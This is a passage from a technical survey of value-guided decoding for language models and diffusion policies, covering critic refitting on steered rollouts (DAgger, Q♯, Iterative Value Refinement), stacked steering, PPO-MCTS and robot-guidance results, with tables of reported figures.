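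The second result covers errors that pull every score toward the threshold c by ε. The filter's expected safety then exceeds that of tokenwise steering by at least 2ε(1 − M − P), where M is the filter's chance of accepting a token whose true value is below c, and P is the chance that tokenwise steering picks one above c. The filter is therefore guaranteed to be safer in expectation if M + P is less than 1. But the comparison requires every filtered token to score at least c, while the scores under tokenwise steering only have to average c, so the filter steers harder even without errors. In four of the five simulated cases, its advantage shrank as the errors grew, for example from 0.17 to 0.11.

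A test that added random noise to the scores has a similar weakness. The filter gave safer responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, which can multiply a token's odds by at most about 1.2. At the highest noise level, the filter lost 6 points of safety on one collection and 3 on another, and gained 1 on the third. Controlled decoding lost no more than 1.5 points on any of them, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter is less sensitive to noise.

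### The same trade-off in offline reinforcement learning

*Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies* (Sun and Cheng, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated robots. The policy refines random noise into an action over 50 steps. One version of the policy is trained on all recorded actions, and another on the fifth that a critic rated highest. At each step, the program compares how likely the partly refined action is under each version. It steers the action toward the second version only once the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, which Sun and Cheng calibrate to a chosen rate of false activations.

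They compared this with guidance that pushes each action directly toward a higher critic score. They counted an action as unfamiliar if it lay far from those recorded in similar states, and measured the percentage of such actions.

| Dataset | Return, evidence threshold | Return, critic guidance | Unfamiliar actions, evidence threshold | Unfamiliar actions, critic guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
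| hopper, training history | 329 | 363 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| halfcheetah, training history | 558 | 598 | 1.1% | 13.1% |
| walker2d, training history | 315 | 373 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| hopper, medium | 744 | 1,176 | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| halfcheetah, medium | 3,526 | 4,404 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| walker2d, medium | 568 | 2,282 | 10.8% | 5.3% |

The cautious method had lower returns than critic guidance on all six datasets. On the training histories, the loss was modest and unfamiliar actions became much rarer. On the walker's medium data, returns fell by three quarters, yet unfamiliar actions still became more common. Compared with critic guidance alone, combining the two methods produced about as many unfamiliar actions and slightly higher returns, though the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. In these tasks, following the critic evidently helped more than it hurt, even where it led to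 unfamiliar actions.

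## Refitting the critic on steered output

A pessimistic critic and a limit on steering are both ways to handle the mismatch when the training data contain only base-model text. A developer who can generate more text can instead steer the model, collect its outputs and train the critic on them.

The new rollouts can take two forms. In a base-finished rollout, the steered policy generates the beginning of a response and the base policy generates the rest, so the reward is a sample of the base value of that beginning. The critic still learns base values, but on prefixes that steering produces, which reduces the coverage error. In a fully steered rollout, the steered policy generates the whole response, so the reward is a sample of the steered value. Training on these rollouts also reduces the continuation error and begins a new round of policy improvement.

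In the A/B example, base-finished rollouts give option B a value of 0.4 in every round. Fully steered rollouts at λ = 4 give it a value of 0.97, because the steered policy then takes b1 97% of the time.

### The origin in imitation learning

Base-finished rollouts come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of a car drifting off the road, so a program trained on them learns little about recovering from a small mistake and goes on to make more. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm called DAgger to solve this problem. The learner drives, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. DAgger adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats.

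In early rounds the expert can share the driving. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that collects the data in round t as

πₜ = βₜ π* + (1 − βₜ) π̂ₜ

where π* is the expert, π̂ₜ is the current learner, and βₜ is the expert's share, which shrinks over time. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert. It did better than earlier methods on both.

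Pooling data from all rounds keeps the critic from relearning old mistakes. Suppose a critic overrates a certain kind of prefix. Steering leads to those prefixes, the new rollouts expose the mistake, and the retrained critic steers elsewhere. The next round's data would then lack those prefixes, and a critic trained only on that data could start to overrate them again. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that any "no-regret" learning rule also works, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single predictor chosen in hindsight.

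DAgger treats every departure from the expert's action as a mistake, even a harmless one. Ross and Bagnell (2014) fixed this in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* with an extension called AggreVaTe. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), the algorithm tries one action at a random moment in each attempt, lets the expert finish the task, and records the total cost from that action on. The learner comes to prefer the actions after which the expert would do best. This is one-step improvement on the expert. In guided decoding, the base policy takes the expert's place.

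Collecting data this way removes the density ratio from the error bound. With an average critic error of 0.01 on base-model text, four blocks and four candidates per block, the bound on the loss was 1.70. If 0.01 is instead the average error on the steered policy's own prefixes, the bound is 0.08. But each refit changes the steered policy and its prefixes, so a low error in one round does not guarantee a low error in the next. The no-regret property instead limits the average error over all rounds. Ross and Bagnell's bound likewise grows only in proportion to the number of decisions, and they note that supervised learning without interaction can't achieve a similar bound.

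### How Q♯ collects its data

Q♯, the method of Zhou and colleagues that steers by soft values, adapts this procedure to language models. Each round has six steps:

1. Build the steered policy from the current critic.
2. For each rollout, draw a switching point h at random from the H positions in the response.
3. Let the steered policy write the first h − 1 tokens.
4. Let the base policy write the rest, and check the answer.
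5. For position h and every later position, store the prefix, the next token and the final reward.
6. Add these examples to those from all earlier rounds, and retrain the critic.

Step 5 leaves out the prefixes before the switch because the steered policy wrote part of what followed them, so their rewards would not be samples of what the base policy achieves alone. The base policy always writes everything after the switch, so the target never changes and examples from the first round are still correct in the last. Q♯ can keep this fixed target without the continuation error that an average-reward critic would retain, because the soft value already accounts for later steering.

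The procedure only partly shifts the training data toward steered text. At any given position, the switching point is equally likely to be anywhere up to that position, so on average the steered policy wrote only half of a training prefix. Each rollout yields one prefix that is entirely steered. Zhou and colleagues found that using all positions after the switch, rather than only that prefix, raised accuracy by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. They measured this in a single round in which the base model wrote everything, so the gain shows the benefit of more examples, not of steered ones.

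In the first round of the experiments, Zhou and colleagues generated 16 unsteered solutions to each training problem and dropped every problem whose solutions were all correct or all wrong. This saves computation but distorts the labels for hard problems. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts have an 85% chance of failing, in which case the problem is dropped. The problems of this difficulty that remain have an average recorded success rate of nearly 7%.

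The first-round critic was fitted only to base rollouts, so it is the baseline for the second. The second round gained 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH, or eight or nine problems in each held-out set of about 750, and further rounds brought no major improvement. The second round also added training data, which may explain some of the gains. A fair test would compare its critic with one trained on a second batch of unsteered solutions, but Zhou and colleagues don't report this comparison.

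Even if the gains are real, they are small compared with the gains that exact soft values would give on these tasks. Refitting on steered prefixes can correct a critic that has seen too little of the relevant text, but it can't help much if a 1-billion-parameter critic is unable to tell whether an 8-billion-parameter model's solution is likely to turn out correct.

### Iterative Value Refinement

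Liu and colleagues refit the critic on fully steered rollouts. They first called their method Iterative Value Function Optimization and published it in 2026 as Iterative Value Refinement. In the first round, the base model writes four responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the critic learns to predict the final score from every prefix. In the second round, the policy writes the responses with tokenwise steering at λ = 2, and the critic learns from the new scores in the same way.

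Most tests used beam search over blocks of text. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward was 3.2 without steering, 4.25 with the base model's critic and 4.3 after a refit. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, it was 2.8 with the base model's critic, 3.1 with the refitted critic and 3.15 after another refit.

The refit therefore barely helped on summaries but helped noticeably on dialogue. Extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain on dialogue. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of base-model responses per prompt, and going from four to five helped only slightly. They did not try eight, which would have matched the total number of responses after two rounds.

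GPT-4 preferred the refitted system's dialogue responses to the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons. It preferred responses from Han and colleagues' method, which learns from base-model responses, to the base model's in 68.5%. This suggests that the higher rewards at least partly reflect better responses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refitting, because the two methods also train their critics differently.

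Some mismatch remains after the refit because the new rollouts come from tokenwise steering at λ = 2, while the tests used a beam search, which steers differently and often more strongly. But collecting data with gentler steering has an advantage, because the rollouts still include options that the current critic underrates, such as B in the A/B example.

Two further experiments suggest that a close match between critic and policy is not always important. A critic trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised that model's average reward for following instructions by 11.8, a 1-billion-parameter model's by 11.5, and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 12.8. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' critic for math helped a 14-billion-parameter model much less than a 7-billion-parameter one. The quality of a response to an ordinary instruction probably depends less than the correctness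 of a math solution on whether a particular model can finish a difficult argument.

The other experiment tested resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. Liu and colleagues trained one critic on a model with safety training and another on an "uncensored" version, then tried both critics on both models.

| Model | Safe responses, unsteered | With the safety-trained model's critic | With the uncensored model's critic |
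|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The uncensored model's critic did better on both models. With only 200 test prompts, the difference on the safety-trained model could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's responses are more diverse. They also contain about five times as many unsafe examples to learn from. Refitting on steered output could gradually erode this advantage, because failures become rarer in the data as the policy improves.

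### When each steered policy becomes the next base

A refitted critic can steer either the original model or the policy from the round before. Let V₁ be the critic from round one and V₂ the critic from round two. If the second critic reweights the first steered policy, then

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(λV₂) ∝ π0 · exp( λ(V₁ + V₂) )

After n rounds, the exponent contains the sum of all n critics' scores. If the critics give similar scores, this is like steering once at strength nλ. In the two-token example with scores of 0.2 and 0.7, one round at λ = 2 gives a KL divergence of 0.12 from the original model. Two rounds with the same scores give 0.39 and three give 0.64, even though no single round moves the model far from where the previous round left it.

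Liu and colleagues' description is ambiguous about whether steering stacks across rounds. Their pseudocode replaces the base policy with the steered one after each round, but their formula for the steered policy applies only the latest critic to the original model. Stacking also takes more compute, because every earlier critic has to run for each token.

The table shows both versions for the A/B example at λ = 4, with exact values and fully steered rollouts. The KL divergence is always measured from the original model.

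| Round | Reward, original base | KL, original base | Reward, stacked | KL, stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

Stacked steering pushes the policy toward the highest possible reward, so the setting λ = 4 no longer limits how far the policy moves. With a learned critic and a learned reward model, each round takes the output further from the text on which the base model was reliable. The extra movement would be welcome if the critics were exact and the reward measured precisely what the developer wants.

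If every critic steers the original model, the process stops after two rounds here. In general, exact values stop changing after at most H rounds. The value of the last action is the final reward, so the steered policy's last decision is correct for the chosen λ after the first round and stays the same in later rounds. The second round gives final values for the decision before it, and so on back to the first decision.

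The resulting policy is still not optimal for the chosen penalty of η = 1/λ = 0.25 per unit of divergence. Steering by exact soft values is optimal at this penalty and gives a reward of 0.85 at a divergence of 0.58. After subtracting the penalty, the refitted critic scores about 0.01 below this optimum, and the base model's critic scores 0.07 below it. The refitted critic steers slightly too hard toward B because its values include the rewards from later steering but not the resulting divergence.

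### Keeping the critic from training

PPO trains a critic, or value network, alongside the policy, and developers usually discard it once training ends. Liu, Cohen and Pasunuru (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide the finished policy with Monte Carlo tree search, a method they called PPO-MCTS. The search repeatedly extends promising partial texts, scores them with the value network and uses the scores to revise its estimates for the possible next tokens. On four text-generation tasks, PPO-MCTS produced text that fitted the desired preferences much better than the PPO policy did alone.

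The value network from PPO training learned from text by nearly the same policy that it guides, which removes most of the mismatch at the start. But it estimates the reward that the PPO policy would earn without search, so continuation error returns as soon as the search begins. The search tree can correct some of this error, because as the search explores the better continuations of a prefix, the prefix's estimate moves from what the policy would earn on average toward what a guided policy could earn. The approach requires a value network left over from training, which methods such as DPO don't produce because they learn directly from pairs of better and worse responses.

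### Evidence from robot policies

The clearest comparison of steered and unsteered rollouts in equal numbers comes from robotics. In *ReGuide*, Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on 10 to 80 demonstrations per task, then guided them with a dynamics model, which predicts the situation an action will lead to. The guidance pushes actions toward situations that resemble the demonstrations, but only when the robot has drifted away from them and not so far that the predictions become unreliable. Lin and colleagues added the successful guided rollouts to the demonstrations and trained a new policy from scratch. They did the same with equal numbers of unguided rollouts. The table gives the new policies' success rates (%) without guidance.

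| Task | Added rollouts | Unguided rollouts | Guided rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 8 | 50.9 | 53.2 |
| Can | 15 | 57.6 | 67.6 |
| Can | 23 | 55.3 | 62.6 |
| Square | 15 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Square | 30 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Square | 45 | 64.8 | 68.9 |
| Transport | 5 | 54.4 | 63.2 |
| Transport | 10 | 59.2 | 68.2 |
| Transport | 15 | 60.8 | 65.4 |

Guided rollouts did better in all nine comparisons, by 7 points on average. Lin and colleagues report an advantage of 7 to 10 points on Can and Square, which matches the gap between the best results from each kind of data. At individual dataset sizes, the gap ranges from 2 to 13 points. Each success rate comes from 2,500 attempts by a single trained policy, so the reported errors don't include variation between training runs. That variation may be large, since adding guided rollouts sometimes lowered the success rate by several points.

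Guidance without retraining raised success on these tasks by only 1 to 5 points, so the guided rollouts were valuable mostly as training data. Lin and colleagues attribute that value to recoveries, in which the robot drifts off course and the guidance brings it back. Unguided successes contain fewer recoveries.

This is only indirect evidence about critics, because Lin and colleagues refit the policy and leave the dynamics model unchanged. They also discard all failures. A policy can learn by copying successes, but a critic trained only on successes would predict success everywhere. The results do support the idea that steered rollouts contain information missing from the same number of unsteered rollouts.

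A second round of guided rollouts and fine-tuning raised the best success rate on all four tasks in the study, including from 65% to 69% on Transport and from 16% to 24% on the hardest task, Tool Hang. The second round also tried more dataset sizes than the first on every task, which somewhat inflates its best result. Lin and colleagues saw diminishing returns and suspect that the old dynamics model no longer suited the new policy, the same kind of mismatch that affects the critic.

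### Cost and moving targets

Steered rollouts take more tokens to generate than unsteered ones. With blockwise selection among K candidates, each steered block requires generating K blocks. A fully steered rollout therefore generates K tokens per labeled prefix, compared with one for an unsteered rollout. A base-finished rollout switches to the base model halfway on average and labels only the prefixes after the switch, so it generates K + 1 tokens per label. For K = 4, the two methods need 4 and 5 times as many tokens per label as unsteered data. Having the base model finish the same steered prefix several times would spread the prefix's tokens over more rollouts and reduce the noise in the labels.

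Tokenwise steering wastes less text because it doesn't generate blocks and then discard them. Zhou and colleagues score only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which takes one extra pass of the small critic. They found that this worked about as well as scoring the whole vocabulary.

Labels from fully steered rollouts take slightly less compute to produce, but they go out of date as the policy changes. If a developer trains one critic on equal numbers of rollouts from the base model and the first steered policy in the A/B example at λ = 4, the average label for B is about 0.62, although B's value under the steered policy is 0.97. Pooling protects DAgger from forgetting, but here it preserves part of the continuation error. If the developer discards the old data instead, each critic has fewer examples, and the cycle of correcting and forgetting mistakes can return. Liu and colleagues'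 algorithm trains each round on that round's responses.

Base-finished rollouts avoid this dilemma, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the average gap between Q♯'s steered policies and the best one shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution of rewards and that its learning rule has the no-regret property. It also assumes that the algorithm tries a completely random token at each switching point, and the resulting bound is proportional to the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the bound guarantees nothing until after an enormous number of rounds. The practical version takes that token from the base model and runs two large rounds, so the proof supports the design but doesn't establish how close two rounds come to the best policy.
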